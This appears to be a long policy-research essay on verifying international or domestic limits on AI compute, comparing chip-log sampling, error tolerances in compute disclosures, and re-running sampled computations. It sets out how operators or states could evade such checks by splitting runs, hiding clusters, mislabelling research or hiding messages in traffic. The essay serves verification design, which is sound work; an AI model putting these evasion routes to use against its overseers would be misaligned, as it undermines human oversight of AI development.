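Inspectors then examine a random sample of chips and ask the operator to account for the snapshots. A snapshot that matches no declared run suggests a hidden one. The design is meant to avoid exposing the operator's models or data, and it does not cover consumer devices.

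Shavit calculates how many chips inspectors must sample each year to catch runs of different sizes. Under the formula above, inspectors need about twice as many checks to catch a run half as large, because it uses half as many chips for the same period.

The logs matter because they keep a record of each chip's past work. Suppose, for illustration, that a run of 33,600 GPU-hours is hidden in a fleet of 10,000 chips, and that each chip takes snapshots at random moments, once a day on average. If k chips each spend h hours on the run, the expected number of chips left with at least one incriminating snapshot is k(1 − e^(−h/24)).

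| How the operator spreads the run | Chips with a snapshot | Checks for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 100 chips for 336 hours | 100 | 299 |
| 1,000 chips for 33.6 hours | 753 | 39 |
| 10,000 chips for 3.4 hours | 1,306 | 22 |

Spreading the work thinly therefore makes it easier to detect. Without logs, an inspector could see only what a chip was doing at the time of the check. The inspector would have the same 1% chance per check in the first case, and might miss the last one altogether by arriving on the wrong day.

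Stretching the run doesn't help the operator much either. If the run uses 50 chips for four weeks instead of 100 chips for two, each check is half as likely to hit one of them, but inspectors who make 299 checks a fortnight will make 598 before the run ends. The overall chance of detection is still 95%. The operator does gain some delay, because the chance of detection in the first fortnight falls from 95% to 78%, but only half the work is done by then.

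Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, roughly calculated that the direct costs of inspecting AI chips would be similar to or lower than those that states accept for nuclear safeguards. But the inspections would depend on chips with trustworthy logging, which somebody would first have to develop.

### What has changed since 2023

That development has been slow. In late 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, relied on an earlier estimate that on-chip mechanisms able to withstand covert tampering by a state would take two to five years, and they knew of no significant progress since. Recent designs have therefore moved much of the evidence-gathering off the chip. Baker and colleagues describe network taps, which intercept data passing between chips, and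 power sensors, some versions of which engineers could add to existing data centres. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design that randomly samples records of computations instead of chips.

Training has also become less tied to one place. Scher and Thiergart expect an operator could combine many separate clusters of about 5,000 chips, and they think a state that already had the chips could probably hide each cluster. Tracking only data centres would then miss much of the compute, so they want the verifier to track the chips themselves, as Shavit also proposed.

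Shavit's scheme has the most trouble with a change in what regulators want to detect. A snapshot of weights is good evidence that a chip took part in training a particular model. But the pacing proposals of 2026 also count internal inference as research, and a snapshot can't be used to distinguish internal inference from serving customers. A chip running an approved model holds exactly the same weights whether the requests come from customers or the company's own AI agents. An inspector would need to know who sent the request and what the output was for, which is more intrusive.

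### The quantities in later proposals

Most later proposals state their thresholds in other units, mainly the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. The ban would start at 10^23 for further training of existing models. Any cluster with the capacity of more than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility.

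Converting these thresholds into GPU-hours requires an assumption about how efficiently the chips run. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic at half the chip's theoretical speed, which they call "realistic but optimistic". An H100 then performs about 3.6 × 10^18 operations an hour. At that rate, 16 H100s would perform 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 FLOP in two years.

Baker and colleagues set out to verify "large-scale" use, meaning thousands of chips over multiple months. The smallest amount that naturally fits this description is 2,000 chips for two months.

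| Quantity | H100-hours | Share of a fortnight's capacity at 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP (MIRI draft, monitoring starts) | 2,800 | 0.08% |
| 16 H100s for a fortnight (MIRI draft, largest unmonitored cluster) | 5,400 | 0.16% |
| 10^23 FLOP (MIRI draft, ban on further training) | 28,000 | 0.8% |
| 10^24 FLOP (MIRI draft, ban on new training) | 281,000 | 8.4% |
| 2,000 chips for two months (Baker and colleagues, low reading) | 2.9 million | 87% |

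The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of about a thousand. Less efficient work would take more GPU-hours; 16-bit arithmetic, for example, would double the figures in the FLOP rows. A cautious verifier should therefore use the low figures.

Other proposals don't narrow the range. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight plans for international agreements. Four specify no threshold because they focus on verification methods. Of the other four, one would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, one above 10^25, and two above 10^27. At the same efficiency, these thresholds range from 281,000 to 281 million H100-hours.

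These figures differ partly because they serve different purposes. The figure from Baker and colleagues defines which activities their verification methods cover, while the MIRI figures are legal limits. Neither is quite a significant quantity, which in nuclear safeguards is a goal for inspectors, not an allowance for states. A regime could ban *all* undeclared research and still design its inspections to detect hidden use of a certain size.

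The MIRI draft comes closest to the nuclear reasoning, because Scher and colleagues consider how long a given stock of chips would take to produce something dangerous, much as the IAEA does with conversion times. Sixteen H100s could cross the monitoring threshold in a week but would need two years to train a banned model, which is impractically long. They also chose sixteen because that many H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any private individual would own them, and because a lower limit would be even harder to enforce. They set the ban threshold slightly below the compute used to train leading models of August 2025 (DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP) to allow for better algorithms. They admit that nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous, and call their numbers guesses. The IAEA based its 8 kg figure on much firmer physics, and critics still dispute it by a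 factor of eight.

These figures mainly concern single training runs, and the amount of hidden compute that would noticeably speed up research may be quite different. But they do show the scale of the inspectors' task, which is probably the best argument for fixing a significant quantity. Suppose that 2,000 chips in a fleet of 300,000 H100s, or 0.67% of capacity, are doing undeclared work, and that the balance has a standard error of 1% of capacity. With the alarm set for 5% false alarms, each balance would have only a 16% chance of detecting the hidden work. Random checks of about 450 chips would have a 95% chance, provided that inspectors recognised the hidden work when they found it.

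The case for fixing a significant quantity weakens as that quantity shrinks. To catch 16 hidden chips in the same fleet with the same probability, inspectors would need to check about 51,000 chips, or one in six. At that point continuous monitoring of every chip starts to look simpler, and the MIRI draft calls for continuous verification at declared sites.

Compute also differs from plutonium in how quickly someone can divert a significant quantity. At the assumed efficiency, the full fleet of 300,000 chips could perform 10^24 operations in about 56 minutes, and it could supply the 2.9 million GPU-hours in the bottom row of the table in less than ten hours. An inspector who watches for two months of unusual activity on 2,000 chips might miss a single night of it across the whole fleet, so the checks have to cover past as well as current activity.

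### Inventories and the chips that nobody listed

Drawing a random sample requires a complete list. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for an AI counterpart to each of 24 IAEA tools and judged each counterpart's feasibility on technical, institutional, political and timing grounds. One tool is the physical inventory listing, in which a nuclear plant itemises all its material by type, quantity, form and location. The IAEA uses this list in the material balance.

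As a counterpart, Krawec proposes a confidential "Hardware Inventory Report" from each data centre, covering chips, processors, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment. The report would provide the capacity figures for a compute account, but the entries for research, customer service and idle time would need separate evidence of use.

Krawec rates the feasibility of such reports as low for now. Data centre operators presumably know what they own, but no central body has the power to demand the lists. Voluntary disclosure by developers gets a medium rating and a public database of open-source information a high one, but neither would give a verifier a complete list of chips.

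The MIRI draft would create the missing body. States would have to register all their larger clusters within 120 days, with serial numbers where available, and then update the register at least every 90 days. Inspectors could start checking such a register fairly soon. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes physical inspection as deployable today, though labour-intensive and unable to monitor continuously.

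Chips missing from the register are the harder problem, because the sampling formula does not cover them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from the research group Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

A hidden site is much easier to find if it is large. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on such a small building. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. In one test on satellite images, an automated classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that four is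 a tiny sample and that intelligence agencies may do much better, but they also warn that deliberate concealment could hide larger sites too.

Setting the significant quantity at 16 chips, or even 1,000, would require verifiers to detect far smaller violations inside declared data centres than anyone can currently detect outside them. A verifier might still want a figure that low for declared sites, where it can detect smaller violations, but it shouldn't present that figure as the smallest violation the whole regime would catch.

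### Splitting a use into smaller pieces

Any fixed quantity gives an operator a reason to stay just below it. Banks face the same problem when money launderers split a large payment to avoid a reporting threshold. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, consider three ways an operator might avoid a threshold on AI training: running parts of a training run one after another, running them in parallel under several accounts, or disguising the work as something else.

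Seferis and Fist propose that cloud providers identify their customers, keep basic measurements of every job and share reports on the large ones. For each job, the provider compares the number of operations, the speed and the data rate between servers with three thresholds. A job above all three counts as training, and a job above any one counts as potential training. If the legal limit is 10^26 operations, they suggest a threshold of 10^24 for individual jobs, so that pieces of a larger run still show up.

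The provider then adds up a customer's flagged jobs, combining jobs that ran in sequence and parallel jobs that exchanged more than a certain amount of data. If the total exceeds the legal limit, or the combined speed is too high, inspectors examine the jobs more closely. The speed threshold is meant to make slow evasion pointless, because an operator who stays below it should need at least three years to train a frontier model. For a run of 10^26 operations, the threshold is about 10^18 operations per second, or the output of a little over 1,000 H100s at the efficiency assumed above.

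Seferis and Fist argue for the method using scenarios. They ran no experiments on real or simulated jobs, so there are no measured error rates to compare with the 95% and 5% used in nuclear safeguards. They deliberately prefer false alarms to missed training runs because they assume that only a few companies can afford frontier training, so extra inspections would not cost too much.

The reasoning is fairly convincing for a single large training run. Dividing a run into consecutive pieces doesn't change its total compute, and disguising it with fake activity doesn't remove the operations that the training needs. Pieces that run in parallel normally have to exchange updates to the model, which creates traffic that a provider can measure. Some decentralised training methods reduce this traffic by a factor of 500, but the experiments that Seferis and Fist cite used four servers with eight H100s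 each and models of at most a billion parameters. They argue that the traffic from a frontier model would be conspicuous even after such a reduction, but concede that their method fails if decentralised training ever works with almost no communication.

The reply is much weaker for research. A company that tests a thousand ideas in a thousand small experiments doesn't need to pass model updates between them, so the method wouldn't add up experiments that run in parallel. Serving customers creates the opposite problem, because a popular chatbot easily exceeds the thresholds for operations and speed, and the provider would flag most of the fleet as potential training. Inspectors would learn very little from that flag at a company that devotes 70% of its compute to customers.

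The significant quantity is better defined as the total compute one operator uses for undeclared research, at all its sites, over a stated period. Splitting the research into smaller runs then doesn't reduce the total, and it doesn't change the sampling formula either. If 1% of GPU-hours are undeclared research, a randomly chosen hour has a 1% chance of being one of them, whether they belong to one run or a thousand experiments. Splitting can still make each piece harder to recognise. If inspectors recognise only one in ten of the undeclared hours they examine, they need 2,995 checks instead of 299.

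A significant quantity fixed as a total still needs regular revision. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of about three each year. On that trend, what takes 10^24 operations today would take about 3.7 × 10^22 in three years. A verifier who lowered the significant quantity to match would need 27 times as many checks in a fleet of the same size, or about 8,100 instead of 299. The MIRI draft allows for this trend by letting the head of its technical body change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both agree to it.

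## The case for accepting a stated percentage of error

A fixed significant quantity requires someone to decide how many hidden GPU-hours are dangerous, and so far the candidate figures differ by a factor of a thousand. A regime could instead work out how accurate a company's accounts can realistically be, publish the error as a percentage, and set the limit on research low enough that the error is tolerable. This approach suits the 15% cap on capabilities research that Larsen and Dean modelled, because the cap is also a percentage of each company's compute.

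The accounts would come from a scheme called verified compute allocation disclosures (VCAD). Lifland made the general case for it on 10 November 2026, and Larsen and Dean published a detailed design a week later.

### From log entries to published shares

The company starts by logging every workload on its chips. Each entry gives the GPU-hours, chip type, time window and user or owner. Entries for research jobs also include the code and datasets. Entries for customer requests include the model that answered, the number of tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) and whether the exchange will be used in training. They also include a transcript, unless the company has agreed to keep none of the customer's data.

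The entries also point to each other, such as the entry for an internal AI agent and the entry for an experiment it launches. These links help an auditor distinguish internal inference from inference for customers, which snapshots of model weights can't do.

Next, the company converts all the hours to equivalent hours on one reference chip and uses AI classifiers and human reviewers to sort the jobs into categories. Work that improves capabilities to any degree counts as capabilities research, even if it also makes the models safer. The company then estimates its idle time.

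About every two weeks, it publishes the resulting shares. The report also covers the method, the chip-conversion ratios, any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve and an estimate of the error rate. An outside auditor verifies it. Larsen and Dean give an example of such a disclosure for a company at full speed, and another for the same company after it has moved compute away from research:

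| Use | Full speed | After reallocation |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer traffic that the company later trains on | 2% | about 1% |
| Safeguard classifiers (monitors for misuse) | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Traffic that feeds into training counts towards capabilities, which brings the totals to 66% and 20%. The second column therefore illustrates a somewhat looser limit than the 15% cap.

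Each disclosure would also describe a number of non-capabilities projects, perhaps 30, drawn at random in proportion to their compute. If 10% of the compute in the non-capabilities R&D line actually went to capabilities research, there is a 96% chance that at least one of the 30 projects would be mislabelled. With the whole line at 11% of the fleet, that would catch a misuse of only about 1% of all compute. But the company writes the descriptions, and a capabilities experiment can often pass for a safety experiment in a short summary, so the auditor would also have to look at the code.

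### What the 6% could be a percentage of

Larsen and Dean don't think this basic version is good enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They estimate that with additional auditing measures, "we could limit error to ~6%, even under significant adversarial pressure". Their one-line summary of the estimate doesn't list the errors it includes or specify what the 6% is a percentage of, which matters a great deal.

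Consider a company that declares exactly 15% of its compute as capabilities research. If all the errors hide research, the true share could be any of these:

| Base of the 6% | True research share | Excess over the cap |
|---|---|---|
| The research actually done | 16.0% | 6% |
| All compute not declared as research | 20.1% | 34% |
| All compute | 21.0% | 40% |

The error hardly matters on the first reading, but on the last it lets the company do 40% more research than the rule allows. An error of six percentage points also matters more as the cap tightens. At full speed, with 66% of compute going to capabilities, it is about a tenth of that share. Under a 10% cap, which Lifland uses as an example, it is 60% of the allowed share.

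The compute reported as idle, 7% of the total in both example disclosures, gives a rough idea of what auditors would have to achieve. An auditor who took the company's word for that figure could not limit the error to 6% of all compute. The auditor would need independent evidence that most of the chips reported as idle were idle, and getting that evidence depends partly on how precisely anyone can meter the chips.

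It also matters whether 6% is a ceiling or a typical error. "Limit error to" suggests a ceiling, so a cheat could divert at most 6% of compute undetected. Under the nuclear test, with false alarms at 5%, that might mean the audit detects a 6% diversion nine times out of ten, which would make sigma about 2% of compute. If 6% were instead the threshold for raising an alarm, sigma would be 3.6%, and a diversion would have to reach 10.7% to be detected that often. If 6% were sigma itself, the diversion would have to reach 17.6%, which is more than the entire research budget under a 15% cap.

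A disclosure that gives only an "error rate" of 6% is not much use to a regulator. It would also have to state what the 6% is a percentage of, whether the reported figure could be too high, too low or either, and how likely the true figure is to differ from it by more than 6%.

### Misclassified work and missing chips

Lifland says the auditor has to check for two problems. One is classification error, where the compute the auditor can see doesn't follow the claimed allocation. The other is missing compute, where the company is using other compute the auditor can't see.

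Mislabeling declared chips and running undeclared ones can hide the same amount of research, but they affect the percentages differently. A company might declare 10,000 chips and openly use 1,500 of them for research. If another 600 of the declared chips do research under a false label, the true share is 21%. If the company instead does that research on 600 extra chips that no auditor knows about, the share is 2,100 out of 10,600, or 19.8%. Reading more log entries would help expose the false labels but not the extra chips, which have no entries.

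Classification errors can also cancel out. Suppose the same company's true research share is 15%, and its classifiers miss a tenth of the research and wrongly count 2% of everything else as research. The declared share is 13.5% + 1.7% = 15.2%, which is nearly correct even though 3.2% of the company's compute has the wrong label. Someone who checked only the total would overestimate the classifiers' accuracy.

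Westover and Sheffield would deliberately err towards counting harmless work as capabilities research, on the rule that "false-positives are better than false-negatives". They would therefore count doubtful jobs as research. The remaining mistakes would mostly make a company look worse than it is, so a regulator could be fairly relaxed about them.

The company has more reason to worry about overcounting. If it does 15% capabilities research and 11% safety research, and the classifiers wrongly count a fifth of the safety work, its declared share rises to 17.2%. It then has to cut 2.2 percentage points, and the misclassified safety work is an obvious candidate because it uses up the research allowance without improving the product. A rule that overcounts research could therefore reduce the safety work that the slowdown was supposed to make time for.

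Westover and Sheffield acknowledge that overcounting can go too far. They reject classifying everything an AI company does as capabilities research, even though that rule would be simple and very hard to game. They want companies to be free to spend the rest of their compute on safety, and they value outside access to models because it spreads both power and information about what the models can do. If their definition proves too difficult to apply, though, they would consider dropping the exemptions for narrow safety work or narrow product development.

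They also treat activities that need little compute as negligible. This saves the auditor a lot of work, but it is safe only if the auditor adds up the compute used by small experiments before deciding that it is negligible.

The AI Futures Project's August proposals would avoid some of these judgements by making companies publish the code and results of research they count as safety work, with limited exceptions, rather than asking auditors to decide whether it is really about safety. A company that used its safety allocation for capabilities research would pay for all the compute and share the benefits with its competitors. The group suggests starting with a safety minimum of about 5% of compute, which would be tolerable even if all of it effectively went to capabilities, and raising it to perhaps 25% once the arrangement works.

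The group's forecasts also allow for error. With 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety, only 5% remains for capabilities research. The group assumes that safety work will unintentionally advance capabilities as much as another 5% would. It therefore plans for twice the nominal amount of capabilities research, a much larger relative error than the 40% in the table above.

A company can gain research that its log doesn't reveal, even if every entry is correct. An outside firm might use the company's models as an ordinary customer, generate training data with them and sell the data back. The log would correctly record that work as serving a customer. The company might also do its research with a competitor's models, and the compute would then appear in the competitor's accounts. Larsen and Dean count such external compute among the attacks that worry them most, along with misclassification,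 partly because both can happen without anyone telling an outright lie. They want each disclosure to state explicitly that the company isn't using external compute in this way or misclassifying its work. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customer data.

Replacing the cap with another rule wouldn't remove the classification problem. The main alternative is a deployment lag, under which a company may use only models above a certain age, say nine months, for AI research. An auditor who enforces a lag still has to decide which of a model's activities count as AI research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge caps to be similarly good or slightly better than lags, and would ideally combine the two.

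### How financial auditors set a tolerance

Financial auditors also have to sign off on accounts that they know contain errors. Under ISA 530, the international standard on audit sampling, an auditor sets a "tolerable misstatement" before deciding how large a sample to take. The auditor then seeks an appropriate level of assurance that the actual misstatement doesn't exceed this amount of money.

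A common method is to pick individual dollars at random from an account and examine the invoice that each belongs to. If the auditor expects to find no errors and wants 95% confidence, the sample size is roughly

**n = 3 × account balance / tolerable misstatement**

For customer debts of $10 million and a tolerable misstatement of $500,000, the auditor needs to sample 60 individual dollars and check the invoice each one belongs to. If all the invoices are genuine and correct, the auditor can be 95% confident that the account is overstated by no more than $500,000. For a tolerance of $100,000, the sample rises to 300. This is the same calculation as for hidden chips, where a 95% chance of detection took about 3/f checks.

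An auditor of compute could pick random GPU-hours and trace each one to the job that used it. A sample of about 50 hours would be enough to detect mislabelled research amounting to 6% of all compute, and about 300 would be enough for 1%. Even 300 is not many for a company that spends billions on chips. If 6% is the best that strong auditing can do, the reason is probably mostly the difficulty of judging what a job was for, or compute that never appears in the log, rather than small samples.

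Accountants also have to decide what a percentage of error should be a percentage of. By a common rule of thumb, errors in a company's accounts matter if they total more than 5% of pre-tax profit. For a company with revenue of $1 billion and a pre-tax profit of $50 million, that is $2.5 million. Five percent of revenue would be $50 million, as much as the entire profit. Capabilities research under a tight cap is like profit in that it is a small number next to much larger ones.

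Auditors normally work to a stricter threshold for individual accounts than for the accounts as a whole, because small undetected errors can add up. If they find a misstatement within the tolerance, they still ask the company to correct it unless it is trivial, and they treat deliberate misstatement as serious even when the amount is small. A compute regime should likewise not treat a 6% tolerance for error as permission to do 6% more research, and an auditor who finds a hidden training run shouldn't ignore it because it fits within the margin.

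### Designing the cap around the error

If a government wants the true research share to stay below 15%, and the accounts could understate research by six percentage points, it has to set the declared limit at 9%. This keeps a company that cheats by the whole margin to 15%, but it also holds honest companies to 40% less research than the government was willing to allow. That is a heavy restriction, but it gives honest companies a reason to help the auditors, because the limit can rise to 12% if better logging halves the error.

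A government could also leave the limit at 15% and accept that some companies may reach 21%. Research compute would still fall by 68% from its 66% share in the full-speed example, compared with 77% under perfect compliance, though research speed may not fall in proportion. The strongest point in favour of a percentage tolerance is that most of the cut remains even if the auditors are wrong by the full 6% of compute, so the accounts can be far less accurate than a nuclear inspector would want.

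A percentage tolerance works much less well for a regime meant to prevent particular training runs. In a fleet of 300,000 H100s, 6% is 18,000 chips. In two weeks they could supply about 6 million GPU-hours, enough for more than twenty training runs at the 10^24 FLOP limit in the MIRI draft. In a fleet of 10,000, the same percentage wouldn't be enough for one. A percentage makes sense if the aim is to slow a company's research relative to what it could otherwise do, but if a single hidden run would be dangerous, the tolerance has to be an absolute amount.

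### Companies and states

An error rate measured at cooperative companies is a poor guide to the errors to expect from a government that is determined to cheat. Honest mistakes partly cancel because some overstate compute use and others understate it, whereas a cheating government can use every doubtful entry to hide research. A state can also tamper with hardware before it reaches the data centre or build sites unknown to auditors, which a company would struggle to do unnoticed.

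*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft design for verification between rival states, says that checking only a total, such as the fraction of compute that goes on training rather than inference, would probably not be enough against covert AI development. The verifier would also need evidence about individual workloads. The draft warns about anomalies that could be either a malfunction or an evasion, because the threat of detection deters a cheat less if it knows it can plausibly blame a malfunction. A published error rate makes this worse, because a state whose accounts are 5% out can point to the official 6% and say that nothing unusual has happened.

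Advocates of disclosure largely accept that verifying states' compliance is different from verifying companies'. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors embedded in the companies, backed by government enforcement, should be enough for domestic rules. It thinks staff interviews and whistleblower protections might even be enough to verify the allocation of compute if the penalties were harsh. For an international agreement, it wants more robust hardware-based checks, such as network taps, and recommends developing them now.

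For companies, Larsen and Dean rely heavily on liability. They expect that a duty to disclose, with real penalties for misreporting, would prompt a good deal of internal checking, because the chief executive and the board would want to be very sure they weren't signing something false. They admit that executives might still lie, that staff might game the categories, and that there could be a conspiracy unknown to the leadership.

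Companies would also harden the system gradually by building and stress-testing the disclosures voluntarily, so that a government that later wants to impose a cap has a working process to write into law. Larsen and Dean say the year that even a successful cap might gain is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should use the time to put a more durable regime in place.

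This answer is reasonable for American companies, whose employees can speak out and whose directors can be sued. It doesn't work for a rival state, because no court could make its officials afraid to file a false declaration. Trial runs at companies could still teach verifiers which jobs are hard to classify and how often logs lose entries. They could not establish that a hostile government's accounts are accurate to within 6%, and using that figure in a treaty would mean assuming the good behaviour that the treaty was meant to check.

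## The case for checking random computations

A significant quantity and a percentage error both describe how much compute may go missing from a total. Supporters of the third view think that even accurate totals reveal too little. They would make the operator commit to a permanent record of its chips' inputs and outputs, and would test that record by redoing randomly chosen computations.

Naci Cankaya of MIRI makes this argument in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*. He starts from rules that the United States and China might plausibly negotiate. Companies would report every AI system during and after training, run only approved systems even internally, and not use them for banned purposes such as fraud and covert influence campaigns. Compute totals can't show whether anyone has broken these rules, because two data centres could report the same total while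 one runs an approved model and the other a banned one. Cankaya therefore wants evidence detailed enough to identify every forward pass (a single run of data through a model), including when it ran and on what hardware.

Checking a 15% cap on research compute depends on jobs being labelled correctly, even though the cap is only a share of a total and seems to need much less than the requirement above, which Cankaya asks readers whether they find too ambitious. When the operator in the first example booked 352,000 GPU-hours of research as customer service, every column still added up. A verifier who picked some of those jobs at random and examined their inputs and outputs would have a fair chance of noticing that no customer was involved.

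The approach also relies on deterrence. Cryptographers use the term "covert adversary" for someone who cheats only if the cheating is likely to stay secret. Such an adversary is deterred when the probability of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. If the loss is ten times the gain, any detection probability above 10% should be enough. That is far below the 90 to 95% used in nuclear safeguards, but the threshold depends on an estimate of the gain, and a government that expected a decisive lead in AI might accept a high risk of exposure.

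### From recorded traffic to a second run

The method depends on hashes, which are short strings calculated from data. The same data always give the same hash, and in practice nobody can find different data with the same hash. An operator who has given the verifier a hash can keep the data private but can't change them later without the verifier noticing.

In Cankaya's design, a check goes like this:

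1. The operator places its chips inside a guarded boundary, so that all data enter and leave through a few monitored cables. A network tap on each cable copies the traffic.
2. The tap calculates hashes of the traffic and sends only those to the verifier.
3. The operator stores the traffic itself, with a list of what each stretch of it was, such as a reply to a particular request.
4. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random. The operator must bring the matching data into a secured facility on its own site. If the data are missing or don't produce the right hash, the operator has failed the check.
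5. Computers in the facility repeat the declared computation from the recorded input and compare the result with the recorded output. Only a short verdict leaves the building.

The operator doesn't know which records the verifier will pick, so it has to keep all of them accurate. The verifier can also recheck old records with better software, so a false record has to pass later checks as well as current ones.

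Neither side has to trust the other's chips. This matters because nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states would both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices. The facility instead contains at least three separate computers, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party, and a verdict leaves the facility only if they agree. The powerful machines that repeat the computations never receive the recorded answer, so a compromised machine can't copy it.

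Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, worked out the tap in more detail. Their device would sit between the data centre's internal network and the outside world. Besides calculating hashes, it would overwrite or standardise the parts of the traffic in which an operator could most easily hide messages. An optical splitter, which divides a beam of light between two glass fibres, would give the operator a copy of everything sent to the verifier, so the operator could confirm that only hashes had left.

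They acknowledge several gaps. Nobody has yet tested the complete device. The design is for inference for outside customers, and it leaves re-running the computations and guarding the building to others. It also covers only data that cross the boundary, so an operator could still run hidden work inside, and the main difficulty would be getting the results out. Training is harder to monitor than inference because the chips exchange far more data with one another and the boundary may have to enclose a whole cluster.

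The verifier therefore still needs a compute account to show that the declared work left the chips little time for anything else. Re-running a sample helps establish how much time and energy the declared work needs. In discussing power meters, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) points out that a second run on the verifier's own hardware directly measures the energy used by declared work, apart from small differences between machines. The energy use of hidden work remains unknown because the operator chooses how to run it.

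### How many false computations get through

Suppose the facility re-runs a fraction q of all recorded computations, and m of the records are false. The sampling formula for chips then applies, except that the verifier now fixes the share it checks and the operator decides how many false records to risk:

**detection probability = 1 − (1 − q)^m**

If the facility re-runs 0.1% of computations, the chances are:

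| False computations | Probability of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 2,300 | 90% |
| 3,000 | 95% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% |

If there are 1,000 false records, the verifier picks one of them on average, but has a 37% chance of picking none. If a second run exposes a false record only half the time, there must be about 6,000 false records for the verifier to have a 95% chance of detecting at least one.

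Checking a 0.1% sample needn't require much equipment. A facility with 1% of the data centre's compute could do it even if every re-run took ten times as much compute as the original.

How much research fits into 3,000 false computations depends on how large each one is. Cankaya and colleagues assume that a chip produces about 2,000 tokens a second, so a 2,000-token reply takes roughly one GPU-second.

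| Largest computation allowed | Hidden compute caught with 95% probability |
|---|---|
| 1 GPU-second | 50 GPU-minutes |
| 1 GPU-hour | 3,000 GPU-hours |
| 100 GPU-hours | 300,000 GPU-hours |

The last amount is slightly more than the 281,000 GPU-hours at which the MIRI draft's ban on new training runs would apply. Checking a 0.1% sample is therefore extremely strict for chatbot replies but rather weak for large jobs, unless the rules limit the size of a single computation.

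### Limits on the size of each computation

Reuter and colleagues proposed such limits in 2026. The operator first commits to a frozen copy of its model and software, and then must divide its traffic into pairs of inputs and outputs. Each input and output must be below a certain size, and producing the output from the input must take no more than a certain amount of compute. The verifier checks random pairs by re-running them on the frozen copy.

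The limits should allow inference and block large training runs. A million tokens of input take up about 2 megabytes. Training a model on a trillion tokens would need about a million times as much data, and about a million times as much compute as an ordinary long inference job. An operator could try to split the training into small steps, but each step starts from the current state of the training run, which isn't in the frozen copy. For a very large model, that state is about 10 to 20 terabytes, five to ten million times as large as the million-token input, so it would exceed the input limit.

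These margins are large enough to withstand considerable compression. But they depend on how developers train models today, and such limits would give developers a strong reason to look for methods that fit within them. The verifier would also have to add up the pairs, because an operator could otherwise stay under the threshold by splitting its work.

However, the limits don't determine what counts as research, because an AI agent that plans experiments for its own company stays within them just as a customer's chatbot does. A second run would confirm that the approved model wrote the plan, but someone would have to read the plan to learn its purpose. Cankaya suggests placing AI "inspector agents" inside the secured facility, programmed to look for banned uses. They would have more evidence than Shavit's snapshots of model weights provide, because they could see the request and the answer,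 but they would face the borderline cases that trouble Westover and Sheffield.

### Honest runs that do not match

Honest computations sometimes fail a re-run too. Computers round their numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. A calculator that keeps three digits gives 100 if it adds 0.4 to 100 and then adds another 0.4, because it rounds the total down each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. AI chips do billions of such sums, in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software and how many other requests they are handling.

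A tiny numerical difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens a language model chooses, and that changes the rest of the text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites a test in which a model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the most likely token, and produced 80 different answers. A verifier who required identical text would have repeatedly accused an honest operator.

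The proposed method tolerates small differences. The operator and verifier share the random seed used to pick tokens, so that randomness in sampling does not affect the comparison. The verifier runs the whole recorded text through its own copy of the model and checks which token that copy would have picked at each position. A match scores zero, and a mismatch scores higher the more strongly the verifier's copy favors another token. The verifier averages the scores over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold it set beforehand using honest runs on trusted machines.

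With a shared seed, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly, and where they didn't, there were usually only two or three candidates. Karvonen and colleagues then tried to detect altered models, such as those with weights rounded to 4 bits to make them cheaper to run. Within 300 tokens of output, the test separated these from unaltered models with an AUC above 0.999, meaning that a random batch of text from an altered model scores worse than a random batch from an unaltered one more than 999 times in 1,000. A second version of the test, which compares compressed fingerprints of the model's internal calculations, needed only two tokens.

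Small changes were harder to detect when the honest runs came from different types of chip. For one 30-billion-parameter model run on a mix of older and newer Nvidia chips, a slight change in how randomly the model picks its tokens was hard to distinguish from ordinary noise. The test worked much better when both sides used the same chips.

Karvonen and colleagues compare detection rates at a false-alarm rate of 1%. That rate would suit a customer who occasionally tests a supplier, but Cankaya expects a verification system to screen millions of workloads a day. At 1%, a million honest re-runs a day would produce 10,000 false alarms daily. Limiting false alarms to one a year would require a rate of about three in a billion. A verifier could get closer to this by re-running flagged work over longer stretches of text, because averaging reduces random noise but preserves the effect of a real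 alteration. The two sides would still have to agree in advance on how to investigate a mismatch and determine whether it came from error or cheating.

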